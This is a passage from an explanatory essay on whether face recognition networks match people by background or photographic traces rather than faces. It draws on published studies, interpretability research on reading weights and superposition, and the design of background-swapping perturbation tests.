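| Essex | 100 | 42 × 100, top left | 1% | 97% |
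| Yale B | 10 | 100 × 300, top left | 10% | 99% |
| Color FERET | 994 | 100 × 100, top left | about 0.1% | 13.5% |

Two of these results have simple explanations. Most of the ORL rectangles contained a bit of clothing, so the program may have recognised a shirt. The creators of the Essex collection gave each person a different background to study how to separate faces from their surroundings.

The JAFFE result is more surprising because those rectangles look blank. The Yale B pictures have recognisable background objects, but these are apparently the same for everybody, so they alone should not distinguish one person from another. Shamir attributes such results to traces of how the pictures were taken. Small differences in lighting or focus may change the pixel values even when a person cannot see them. If a photographer takes all of one person's pictures in a single session, these traces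 will be similar across that person's pictures and slightly different in the next person's. Shamir therefore suggests that new collections include pictures taken on different days.

The figure for color FERET is low in absolute terms but more than 100 times the chance rate. With only the first ten people in that collection, Shamir got an accuracy of about 61%, compared with 10% by chance, and accuracy fell as he added more people. A faint trace of this kind is therefore less likely to single out one person in a large police gallery than in a small test collection, though it could still move some entries up or down the ranking.

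Shamir also proposed a way to correct the published accuracy of a face recognition method:

P = C − (B − 1/N)

Here C is the method's accuracy on the faces, B is the accuracy possible from the background alone, N is the number of people, and P is supposed to be the method's actual accuracy. If a method recognises 95% of the ORL faces, then P = 0.95 − (0.788 − 0.025) = 0.187, so the method would supposedly recognise fewer than one face in five.

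This correction is too severe. It treats nearly every photograph that the background could identify as one that the method did not recognise by the face, although many photographs can be identified either way. A method that saw only the faces, with everything else blacked out, would also get 18.7% if it recognised 95% of them. Even a perfect method could score no more than 23.7% on ORL. P is better understood as roughly the worst case, in which the method relied on the background wherever the background was sufficient, and C as the best case. The formula can't show where between the two a method lies, because B describes the collection and not what the method did.

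A more informative measure would be the method's accuracy on the 21.2% of ORL photographs that the background program got wrong. If the method still recognised about 95% of those, it probably did not need the background for the rest, although a better background program might have identified some of the photographs this one got wrong.

### How well people do without the face

The six collections came mostly from controlled sessions, but the surroundings in everyday photographs are informative too. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) showed this with human judges in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*. They used Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people that varies widely in pose, lighting and image quality. Its standard test is to say, for each of 6,000 pairs of photographs, whether both show the same person. For each pair, the researchers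 averaged the answers of ten workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

People were right 99.20% of the time with the original photographs. Their accuracy fell to 97.53% when the researchers blacked out everything except the face, which is about three times as many errors. It fell to 94.27%, about seven times as many errors as with the originals, when only the face was blacked out. The face was therefore the better source of information, but the rest of the picture was almost enough by itself.

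The "rest of the picture" let people see hair, clothes and the occasion, such as a press conference or a sports match, and some pairs of photographs came from the same place. These cues would help a person decide whether two photographs belong together, but would be little use if the second came from another day and setting.

Kumar and colleagues' best program, which compared traits such as age and nose shape, scored 85.29% on the same test. The program had access to the face, but people who could not see it did better. The researchers had masked the background and recommended that others do the same. Otherwise, they argued, the surroundings could raise a program's score on this test in a way that would not carry over to real use. Their experiment did not show that any existing program had gained its score this way.

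### A kinship test that needs no family resemblance

Stronger evidence about networks comes from kinship verification, in which a program decides from two pictures of faces whether the people are closely related. The creators of several kinship collections cut the faces of parents and children out of the same family photograph. In *From Same Photo* (2018), Dawson, Zisserman and Nellåker suspected that a network could do well on such collections by checking whether two faces came from one photograph, without comparing the faces for resemblance.

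To test how well this could work on its own, the researchers trained a network only to tell whether two faces came from the same photograph. They searched the web for group photographs of people who were unlikely to be related, using phrases such as "business meeting" and "school students", and collected 24,827 photographs with 145,618 faces. Each positive example was a pair of faces from the same photograph. To make a negative example, they replaced one face in the pair with a face from another photograph. The network achieved an AUC of 0.981 on new pairs. The researchers then tested it on the kinship collections, without any training on families, and counted "same photograph" as "related".

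| Collection | Same-photograph network | Average of published methods | Best published method | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KinFaceW-II | 90.2% | 82.0% | 97.1% | 74.0% |
| TSKinFace | 88.6% | 85.7% | 93.4% | 79.5% |
| KinFaceW-I | 76.8% | 78.3% | 96.9% | 71.0% |
| Cornell KinFace | 76.7% | 79.2% | 94.4% | 67.2% |
| Families in the Wild | 58.6% | 67.2% | 74.9% | not given |

Half of the pairs in KinFaceW-II are related, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. A network that had not been trained to recognize kinship scored 90.2%, higher than the average method designed for the task. On Families in the Wild, it scored only 58.6%. Because the same network was used both times, the difference must come from the datasets, which evidently differ in how often two faces from the same photograph are related.

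Dawson and colleagues conclude that earlier kinship networks probably rely mainly on the same cue. This is plausible because networks readily learn shortcuts, but it is an inference, since the researchers did not alter the pictures given to those networks or examine their hidden units. Similar accuracy alone does not prove that the networks use the same information. The best published method on KinFaceW-II must also have used other information, because it was right about some pairs that the same-photograph network got wrong.

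The cue is also broader than the background. Two faces from one photograph share lighting, colour tone, blur and camera noise, and the crops may overlap if the people stand close together. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the background from the effect of the lighting on the faces.

The first part of the network was an already trained face recognition network, which turned each face into 4,096 activations. Dawson and colleagues kept its weights fixed and trained only the layers after it. The hidden units of a network that had learned to recognise people therefore still carried enough information to tell whether two faces came from the same photograph. Some of this information may have been about the people, since members of a school class or a sports team are often similar in age. Even if the hidden units carry information about a photograph, the face recognition network's matches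 may not depend on it.

### When the background doesn't improve the answer

*Background Hardly Matters* (Ras, Dotsch and colleagues, 2019) found no benefit from background information when networks were trained to predict how strangers would rate the personality of a person in a video blog. The study used 10,000 short clips from 3,060 YouTube videos, usually with one person talking to the camera at home. Predicting these ratings is a different task from recognising someone, but the researchers could separate the face from the room more cleanly than in the kinship collections.

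Earlier studies of the same clips had suggested that the room was informative, but Ras and colleagues found that 83% of the test clips came from videos that had also supplied training clips. A network could have identified a person from the room and reproduced the ratings it had learned for that person. The researchers divided the clips again so that no video appeared in both training and testing.

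They then trained three networks on four versions of the pictures: the face alone, the background alone, both together, and the whole frame. Predictions from the background alone still correlated with the ratings, though significantly less than predictions from the face alone. Adding the background to the face lowered the correlation in all three networks, and the drop was statistically significant in two. The whole frame was not significantly better than the face alone in any network, and it was significantly worse in one.

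The background therefore contained some information about the ratings, but adding it to the face did not improve the networks' predictions. If a combined network had ignored the background, it should have predicted the ratings about as well as a network given only the face. Two of the combined networks did worse, which suggests that the background influenced their outputs and so was part of the basis for them, even though it did not help predict the ratings.

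The design may also have put the background at a disadvantage. The researchers aligned the faces, which made them easier to learn from, but could not do the same for rooms. For the combined version, they joined two finished networks and trained only the final layer, so the earlier layers could not learn combinations of face and room. Even so, a stranger's living room is a poor predictor of how people will rate their personality, whereas in the kinship dataset KinFaceW-II, whether two faces came from the same photograph was a very good predictor of the right answer.

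### What cropping and alignment remove

Modern face matchers avoid much of the problem by removing most of the background before the network receives the picture. The five points that guide the crop are usually the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. A program aligns the face by rotating, resizing and shifting the photograph so that these points land as close as possible to fixed positions. A point (x, y) in the photograph moves to

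x′ = ax − by + t₁

y′ = bx + ay + t₂

where a and b set the rotation and the size, and t₁ and t₂ set the shift. Five points give ten equations for these four numbers, so they will not usually fit exactly, and the program chooses the values with the smallest total squared error. It then cuts out the usual square of 112 by 112 pixels, which is also the input for the network tested in *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian test collection for face recognition.

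Suppose that the eyes are 60 pixels apart in the officer's still and that the fixed positions are 36 pixels apart. The program shrinks the picture to 0.6 of its size, so the final square covers about 187 by 187 pixels of the original. In a high-definition frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, that is 1.7% of the picture. Nothing outside the square reaches the first layer, so a wall there can affect the embedding only by misleading the programs that find the face and its landmarks. An officer who can get the two cropped pictures from the supplier can check by eye, without the weights, whether either shows any wall. If neither does, the match does not depend on the wall as a visible object.

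Alignment removes another possible shortcut by putting every face in the same place, at the same size and angle. The network that told stars from moons by their location could not have done so if someone had first moved every object to the centre.

However, cropping leaves some background in the corners, and may leave more if the head is turned to the side. It also keeps traces of the photographic session in the face itself, such as a colour cast, blur or the direction of the light. Shamir made this point about his own results, which he thought cast doubt even on tests restricted to the face area. The kinship experiment supports him, because its 90.2% on KinFaceW-II came from tight crops, which often left out the chin, the ears and the top of the head.

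Developers also have a reason to leave some space around the face when they crop. In *Analyzing the Impact of Shape & Context on the Face Recognition Performance*, Banerjee, Scheirer and colleagues (2022) further trained a face network on 111,276 real photographs and the same number of computer-generated views of faces. In one version the generated faces appeared on black, and in the other they had a forehead, hair, a neck, clothes and a background. The second version led to better results on IJB-B, a public verification test, with both methods the researchers used to generate the faces. They also cite earlier work in which looser crops improved verification, especially at strict thresholds.

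This does not show that the networks learned to identify people by their surroundings. One of the two methods used artificial people, and an image generator had invented everything around their faces, so the network could not have learned from those images where any real person tends to appear. The test pictures also contained surroundings, so the extra training may just have helped the network cope with them. The experiment did not separate the background from hair, which is a much more reasonable thing for a face matcher to use.

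### Which pixels matter in nine face matchers

Measurements inside recent networks suggest that the background in the crop has a small influence. *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (Borsukiewicz, Klein, Samhi and Bissyandé, 2025) examines nine publicly available face networks using photographs of 1,000 celebrities. For two photographs of the same person, the method estimates which positions in the picture raise the similarity, at each of nine layers near the network's input. A separate program labels every pixel as one of 19 classes, such as nose, hair or background, and the researchers count how many of the important pixels fall into each class.

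They counted first all pixels with a positive effect, then only the strongest 1%. The ranges below cover the nine networks.

| Class | Share of all positive pixels | Share of the strongest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Face, without separately labelled parts | 50.8–59.6% | 48.5–56.6% |
| Nose | 8.0–12.0% | 18.6–29.7% |
| Hair | 7.5–12.8% | 3.2–8.3% |
| Background | 7.5–12.7% | 3.8–8.4% |
| Clothes | 1.1–2.1% | 0.7–1.2% |

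In every network, the background made up a smaller share of the strongest pixels than of all positive pixels, while the nose's share roughly doubled or more, as one would hope in a face matcher. But these shares only count pixels and don't measure how much the similarity depends on each class, so a 5% share for the background does not mean that 5% of a match comes from it.

The background's share also varies widely around the averages. In one of the networks, the background made up 7.7% of all positive pixels across the nine layers, but 22.7% in the first layer. In pictures of one celebrity, its share of the strongest pixels averaged 5.7% but ranged from 0.3% to 28.2%. A low average for a network therefore gives the officer limited reassurance about a particular match, which may be an exception. The nine networks were also public, and a commercial supplier's product may behave differently.

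To check whether the pixels their method had found mattered, Borsukiewicz and colleagues blackened the strongest 1%, which would be about 125 pixels in a crop of 112 by 112. The average cosine similarity between photographs of the same person fell by 0.1148, compared with 0.0286 when they blackened the same number of pixels at random positions. The original similarities averaged 0.46 for women and 0.48 for men, so blackening the chosen pixels reduced similarity by about a quarter, and blackening random ones reduced it by about 6%. The researchers had chosen the positions using only one of the networks, but the effect appeared in all nine.

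This result supports using the map to find important pixels, but it does not test the background's effect. The black pixels could lie anywhere in the picture, and only 4.2% of the strongest pixels were background in the network that supplied the positions. Covering parts of the face may have caused nearly all of the loss. A direct test would replace only the background and measure the similarity again.

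## Reading the weights

Borsukiewicz and colleagues studied nine public face networks by analysing photographs and covering pixels. A seemingly more direct method is to look for the wall in the weights, since they determine everything a network does with a picture. This works perfectly in the simplest models but becomes unreliable with even a single hidden layer.

### Where a weight can be read

A model with one layer and no ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs:

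y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Each input contributes exactly its value multiplied by its weight to the output. Suppose such a model scores photographs by y = 0.9f + 0.2g − 0.5, where f and g again stand for the person's face and the usual wall, and reports a match when y is above 0. For the person in the office, the face contributes 0.9 and the wall 0.2, so the score is 0.6. Removing the wall would lower the score to 0.4, which is still a match, while removing the face would lower it to −0.3, and the model would no longer report a match. Anyone can work this out without running the model, and it holds for every photograph because the wall adds 0.2 whether or not the face is there.

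For weights to be readable, the inputs also have to mean something. A linear model with 37,632 pixel values as inputs would have an exact contribution for each pixel, and a computer could add up the contributions of the pixels that show the wall. But the model would be poor at matching faces, since a slight turn of the head moves the face to other pixels. In a deep image network, only the first layer's weights connect directly to the pixels. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) point out in *Visualizing Weights* that researchers had often displayed first-layer weights as small colour pictures but had rarely looked at the weights between hidden layers.

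### Effects that cancel

In the toy network, rules A and B both use h1, which adds f and g, and h2, which subtracts g from f. The rules differ only in one sign and the constant, but rule A depends on the face and rule B depends on the wall.

Both hidden units that rule A uses respond to the wall, so someone who checked only which units it uses might conclude that A depends on the wall. To get the right answer, they would have to follow each input along every path to the output, multiply the weights on each path, and add up the products. The wall's path through h1 gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and its path through h2 gives −1 × 0.5 = −0.5, for a total of 0.

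| Rule | Face through h1 | Face through h2 | Face in total | Wall through h1 | Wall through h2 | Wall in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In rule A, the wall changes both units, but its effects on the output cancel. In rule B, the effects of the face cancel instead. No single weight or unit shows either cancellation.

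This method gives the right totals because the ReLU never changes h1 or h2 for these inputs. In rule C, multiplying along the paths gives 1 for the face and 1 for the wall, but the ReLU keeps the output at 1 when both are present. Adding the wall changes the output only if the face is absent, so the wall has no fixed contribution.

Larger networks have far too many paths to follow by hand. With three fully connected hidden layers of 1,000 units each, a billion paths connect each pixel to each output, and the ReLUs block different paths for different photographs.

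### Different weights, same network

A and B have almost the same weights but different bases. Two files of weights can also look entirely different yet describe networks that always give the same output.

One reason is that the order of the hidden units is arbitrary. Swapping h1 and h2 along with their weights leaves every output the same. A layer of n units has n! possible orders, which is 6 for the toy network, 3,628,800 for a layer of ten, and a number with 2,568 digits for a layer of 1,000. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, uses the figure for ten to illustrate how hard it can be even to decide whether two networks compute the same function.

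The size of a weight is also partly arbitrary. If someone multiplies the incoming weights and the constant of h2 by 10, the unit computes ReLU(10f − 10g + 10). Since ReLU(10z) = 10 × ReLU(z), its activation becomes ten times as large. Dividing its outgoing weight in rule A by 10, from 0.5 to 0.05, exactly compensates. For the face alone, the activation is now 20 instead of 2, but the unit still contributes 0.05 × 20 = 1. Any positive factor works, and each unit can have its own, so a large weight does not prove a large influence.

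The weights can be changed even more freely where no ReLU separates two layers. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one can multiply a list of activations by an invertible matrix M and build the inverse of M into the weights that follow. This changes what every entry in the list responds to but leaves the outputs the same.

Something similar is true of face embeddings, because a match depends only on the angle between them. Rotating all embeddings together changes their entries but none of their similarities. For example, a quarter turn changes (3, 4) and (4, 3) into (−4, 3) and (−3, 4). The products of their corresponding entries still add up to 24, so the similarity is still 0.96. So there is no particular reason for entry 207 of an embedding to correspond to the nose.

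A ReLU removes most of this freedom because it acts on each unit separately. Elhage and colleagues think this encourages networks to give a feature its own unit. They found that some units in image networks match a recognisable feature, such as a curve, but that this seems rare in language models.

### Features that share units

Rule A recovers the face by calculating 0.5h1 + 0.5h2 − 0.5. Information about the face is spread over two hidden units, and both also carry information about the wall. This is a small example of a distributed representation, in which each feature is encoded across several units and each unit helps to encode several features. Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart set out the idea for artificial networks in 1986.

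Brains seem to do the same. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) describes the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", a brain cell known for responding to pictures of the actress. The cell also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the sitcom *Friends*.

In the toy network, h1 and h2 are enough to recover both f and g exactly. A network can also store more features than it has units, by giving them overlapping directions. This is called superposition. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate it by storing three colours in two dimensions, but their three directions could equally stand for a face, a wall and a pair of glasses:

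face = (1, 0)

wall = (−1/2, √3/2)

glasses = (−1/2, −√3/2)

These are three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The activations of the two units are the sum of the arrows for the features present in the picture. To recover a feature, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching entry of that feature's arrow and adds the products.

| In the picture | Activations | Reading for face | Reading for wall | Reading for glasses |
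|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Face and wall | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the face alone, a ReLU turns the two false readings of −0.5 into zeros, so the result is correct. With the face and the wall, the right two features remain, but at half strength. With the face, the wall and the glasses, the arrows cancel and the activations are the same as for an empty picture. These distortions are called interference. The first unit has no simple meaning, because the face raises its activation and both the wall and the glasses lower it.

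Elhage and colleagues found that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two units and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of the inputs, the network stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

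Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature that is present causes a false reading of cos 72° = 0.31 for each neighbour. The ReLU leaves positive readings in place, but adding −0.31 first reduces these false readings to zero, though it also lowers the true reading from 1 to 0.69. Storing extra features this way is worthwhile if they rarely occur together, which is plausible for photographs, since any one picture lacks most of the things that pictures can show.

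Superposition becomes much easier with more units. If n arrows of length 1 share d dimensions, and n is larger than d, the largest overlap between any two of them is at least

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

For three arrows in two dimensions, the bound is 0.5, the overlap in the example above. For 10,000 arrows in the 512 dimensions of a face embedding, it is only 0.043, so the bound allows far more features than entries with little interference between any two. The interference still adds up when many features are present. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, for certain evenly spread arrows, a network of the kind in the example can identify any combination of features as long as at most on the order of √d are present.

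These results come from very small networks and mathematical models, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. Individual units may also be more useful than superposition suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the hidden units of language models gave as sparse a description as the features produced by sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating overlapping features.

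### Reading an image network

Voss and colleagues compare studying a network to reverse-engineering a computer program from its machine code. In this comparison, the weights are the instructions, but there are no names to show what each value stands for. The researchers tried to supply such names for InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs.

In a convolutional network, the weights from one kind of unit to another form a small grid, with one number for each relative position, so they are easy to draw. The drawing is informative only if the reader knows what the units at both ends respond to, so the researchers labelled each unit with a computer-generated image that strongly activates it. They could then read from the weights leading to a unit that responds to cars that it is activated by windows above and wheels below.

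For connections that run through several layers, they multiplied the weights along the paths, as in the table for rules A and B. In one case, this gave a simpler description of a unit that combined many others, each of which compared black-and-white areas with coloured ones. The multiplied weights showed that together these other units detected an absence of colour in the centre.

In another case, the same method was misleading. Some units detect a boundary between fine and smooth texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. An earlier unit that responds to fine texture excites such a detector in some situations and inhibits it in others. Multiplying the weights adds the two effects together, and the total comes out close to zero, as if the earlier unit had no influence. Because the calculation ignores the non-linear steps, this total hides an influence that depends on the context, whereas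 the zero in rule A correctly showed that the wall did not matter.

Voss and colleagues looked mostly at the largest weights because there were too many small ones to inspect. They say they do not know how much of the computation is in the small ones.

### Large weights that do nothing

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested whether the largest weights are the important ones. Their model had one layer and 2.9 million parameters, and predicted the next token in English text and computer code. Because a hidden unit can have several meanings, they replaced the model's hidden units with 4,096 features that were easier to interpret. They then calculated a "virtual weight" for every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

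For example, the model can correctly complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make predictions worse. Turner and colleagues attribute such weights to superposition. All the connections pass through a list of only 256 numbers, so strengthening a useful connection can also create useless ones. The model still works because other paths usually outweigh them.

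They also found a cancellation like the one in rule A. One feature responded to line breaks in code, but its largest positive weights came from positions in the text, such as the 500th token. Position reached the feature by two paths whose effects almost exactly offset each other, so together they acted much like a constant. Anyone who trusted the largest weights would have thought the feature depended on position, when it depended on the current token and the surrounding code.

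Large weights can be informative, and for a feature that responded to Chinese text they pointed to sensible outputs. To sort useful weights from useless ones, the researchers estimated how much each affected the model's predictions on real text. They could remove the least effective 70% with hardly any loss of performance, and 85% with a modest loss. But writing out every connection had turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights, so the remaining 15% is still about 50 million numbers, 17 times as many as the original model had.

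### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that each unit has only a few connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept during the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 remained.

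The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, a set of connected internal parts, that could still do the task well. They held everything outside the circuit at its average activation. At the same level of task performance, the circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well overall.

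The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One value in it is positive after either kind of opening mark, so it detects that a quotation has opened. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later layer uses the first value to locate the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines whether the closing mark is single or double. Removing the circuits and keeping the rest of the model severely damaged performance on the tasks, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

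The best evidence that the researchers had understood a circuit came from a different task, in which the model has to close a list with one bracket or two. They found that the model detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the preceding text. From this they predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers had learned from the weights that the output depended partly on the length of the list, which should not matter.

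The researchers spent roughly a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as ordinary models of similar ability. At a fixed total size, sparser models are less capable. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is both sparser and more capable, but the researchers had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post about the project by one of the researchers, describes weight sparsity as a straightforward way to exclude interference weights that "comes at a terrible cost".

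Nobody is likely to build a leading model this way, so Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with translators that convert each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect, and the researchers call these results preliminary.

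### Do the circuits describe the network?

A small circuit that performs a task may not be the one the full network uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories, and again usually found smaller circuits in the sparse ones. He then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to learn this, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. A sensible task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 parts. The search can evidently assemble a computation that the full network does not perform, by choosing which parts to switch off.

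Another of Drori's tests resembles the problem with the person in the office. Each sentence contained two names, and the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. In the examples used for the search, the names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could either match the first name or choose the opposite of the second. Drori then tested the circuits on sentences where both names had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it must mostly have used the first name. Many of the circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero, which means they used the second name.

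Drori blames the search method, not sparse training itself. He also switched parts off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues fixed them at their average. He thinks using the average may have given more faithful, though larger, circuits.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. They removed a weight, recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. For one weight, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from". To check a rule, they kept the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it did not. A good rule had to account for at least 75% of the weight's effect in the first case and leave at most 25% in the second. It also had to apply to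 no more than half of the text.

| Model | Weights that passed on the text used to write the rule | Weights that passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori, ordinary | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, ordinary | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages refer to nonzero weights. Many rules for ordinary models seemed to work at first but failed on new text, so an explanation that fits the examples it came from is weak evidence. Using other language models to write the rules changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the ranking of the four models studied stayed the same. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does. Most weights had no reliable rule even in the sparse models, though some may follow rules too complicated for the method to express.

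### Is size the only problem?

Smaller models or better summaries would help if weights are hard to read mainly because there are so many of them, but they might not if the cause is something else about neural networks. Søgaard examines this question by separating two kinds of opacity. A model is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why it generally gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how its parameters resulted from the training data.

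He considers five properties that other writers have blamed for opacity: size, continuous values, non-linearity, hidden units without a defined meaning, and training in small steps whose order matters. He tests each property by adding it to a model that everybody considers transparent, such as a small decision tree, which is a series of if-then questions. If the model becomes opaque, the property is sufficient to cause opacity.

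Only size accounts for inference-opacity, since a decision tree with a million nested questions is as hard to follow as a network. Non-linearity does not, because small decision trees are non-linear and yet easy to understand. Søgaard also gives an example with two ReLU-like steps. The first turns x into 3x + 4 if x is above 30 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The second multiplies that result by 4 and adds 3 if the result is above 15, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A person can still work out that the output is x up to 15, 4x + 3 from there to 30, and 12x + 19 above 30.

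Hidden units do not explain the opacity either, since people also often combine several quantities into one, such as volume and density into mass. Training in small steps makes it hard to understand how a network got its weights (training-opacity), but it cannot make it hard to understand how the network uses them to produce an output (inference-opacity), because two networks with identical weights are equally easy or hard to understand, even if one got its weights by chance.

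The toy network fits this account. It has a non-linear step, effects that cancel each other, and hidden units without obvious meanings, but a table of four photographs was enough to explain it. Søgaard proposes more generally that no small model is inference-opaque.

Equally large models may still differ in how opaque they are. Nobody can keep 37,632 linear contributions in mind, but a computer can add up those that belong to the wall and give the officer the total. No such total exists in general for a network with ReLUs, as rule C showed. Size and non-linearity together therefore prevent a kind of understanding that neither prevents alone. Søgaard anticipates this kind of objection and replies that some networks lack one or more of the five properties, and that he knows of no small model that is opaque. Both points may be true even if non-linearity makes a large model much harder to understand.

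The experiments with sparse models don't settle the matter. Drori's sparse and ordinary models had the same layout, and the sparse model had a reliable rule for a far larger share of its nonzero weights. But about 98% of its weights were zero, so Søgaard could count it as the smaller model.

Søgaard also questions whether "black box" is the right term. Every number that a network computes is explicit, and someone could in theory print them all. Voss and colleagues remark that neuroscientists would very much like to have the kind of access to a brain that researchers already have to networks. Søgaard imagines a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnea have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. When she diagnoses another patient who has bushy eyebrows, she may not know whether the eyebrows influenced her, and nobody else can check. He concludes that, in practice, networks are less opaque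 than people.

Even a complete printout would not show the officer what the output would have been with a different wall. But the network can be run again, so anyone with access to a face matcher can replace the wall in the photograph and resubmit it. Mary cannot be tested this way, because nobody can show her the same patient for the first time with thinner eyebrows.

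## Changing the picture and watching the answer

In a perturbation test, someone changes part of the input, such as the wall in a photograph, and measures how the output changes. The tester only needs permission to submit pictures, so the method also works on closed systems, whose weights are unavailable. But a change in the output can have several causes, and the design of the test determines whether the tester can tell them apart.

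### Designing the test

The tester names the suspected feature, in this case the wall, and decides what to replace it with. A face matcher always takes 37,632 numbers as input, so the tester cannot delete the wall's pixels and must instead give them other values, such as black, an average colour or a different wall. A different wall usually makes the most realistic picture. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes one way to make pictures with swapped backgrounds, which it uses to train networks to ignore backgrounds. One program outlines the object in each picture, a second fills the holes that the objects leave in their scenes, and each object then goes onto a randomly chosen scene.

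Everything else should stay the same, including the size, position and lighting of the face. Alignment can interfere with this, because if the new wall causes the landmark program to place the eyes a few pixels from where it placed them before, the face that reaches the network changes too. Swapping the wall in the finished crop avoids the problem.

The tester then compares the outputs, preferably the similarity scores as well as the yes-or-no answers. If the threshold is 0.5 and changing the wall lowers the score from 0.7 to 0.52, the system would still report a match, even though the wall clearly affected the score.

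Swapping the wall behind the face once is not enough, because the new wall might happen to resemble the one in the gallery photograph. The tester can examine the officer's match by trying many walls behind the same face, but examining the matcher in general also requires many people. If 22% of 50 pairs count as matches, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, compared with about 1.3 for the same rate among 1,000 pairs.

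### Why one change at a time can mislead

Rule C in the toy network outputs 1 if the picture contains the person's face, the usual wall or both. For the photograph of the person in the office, replacing either the wall or the face alone leaves the output at 1. Replacing both changes it to 0, so testing one feature at a time can miss features that matter. The picture with the replaced face shows a stranger in front of the usual wall, so the network has also accepted a stranger as the person.

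The remedy is to test the face and the wall in every combination. Suppose a tester submits many pairs of photographs to a face matcher and finds the following (invented) acceptance rates:

| | Same background | Different background | Effect of background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person | 98% | 71% | 27 points |
| Different person | 22% | 1% | 21 points |
| Effect of face | 76 points | 70 points | |

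The average effect of the face is (76 + 70) / 2 = 73 points, and that of the background is (27 + 21) / 2 = 24 points. This matcher relies mainly on the face but also uses the background.

The bottom row of percentages is especially important for a police search. Out of 1,000 strangers photographed against the same wall as the suspect, about 220 would count as matches, compared with about ten if they were photographed elsewhere. A tester who only swapped the wall behind the right person would have found the drop from 98% to 71% but missed these false matches.

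The averages can also be misleading. Rule C would give rates of 100% in three of the cells and 0% in the fourth, so the face and the background would each have an average effect of 50 points. But the effect of the face is zero when the background is the same and 100 points when it is different. The tester should therefore report all four rates.

### Swapping the background behind an object

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, applied this kind of test to object recognition. They sorted photographs from ImageNet into nine classes, such as dogs, birds and vehicles, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges, which could confuse a network even if it ignored the background, so they made two sets of pictures. In one, the new background came from another photograph of the same class, so a dog still appeared where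 dogs usually do. In the other, it came from a photograph of a random class. Both sets had rough edges, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's class.

The results for two ResNet-50 networks show why this control matters. One was trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on pictures of the nine classes.

| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
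|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| New background, same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| New background, random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Difference between the last two sets | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

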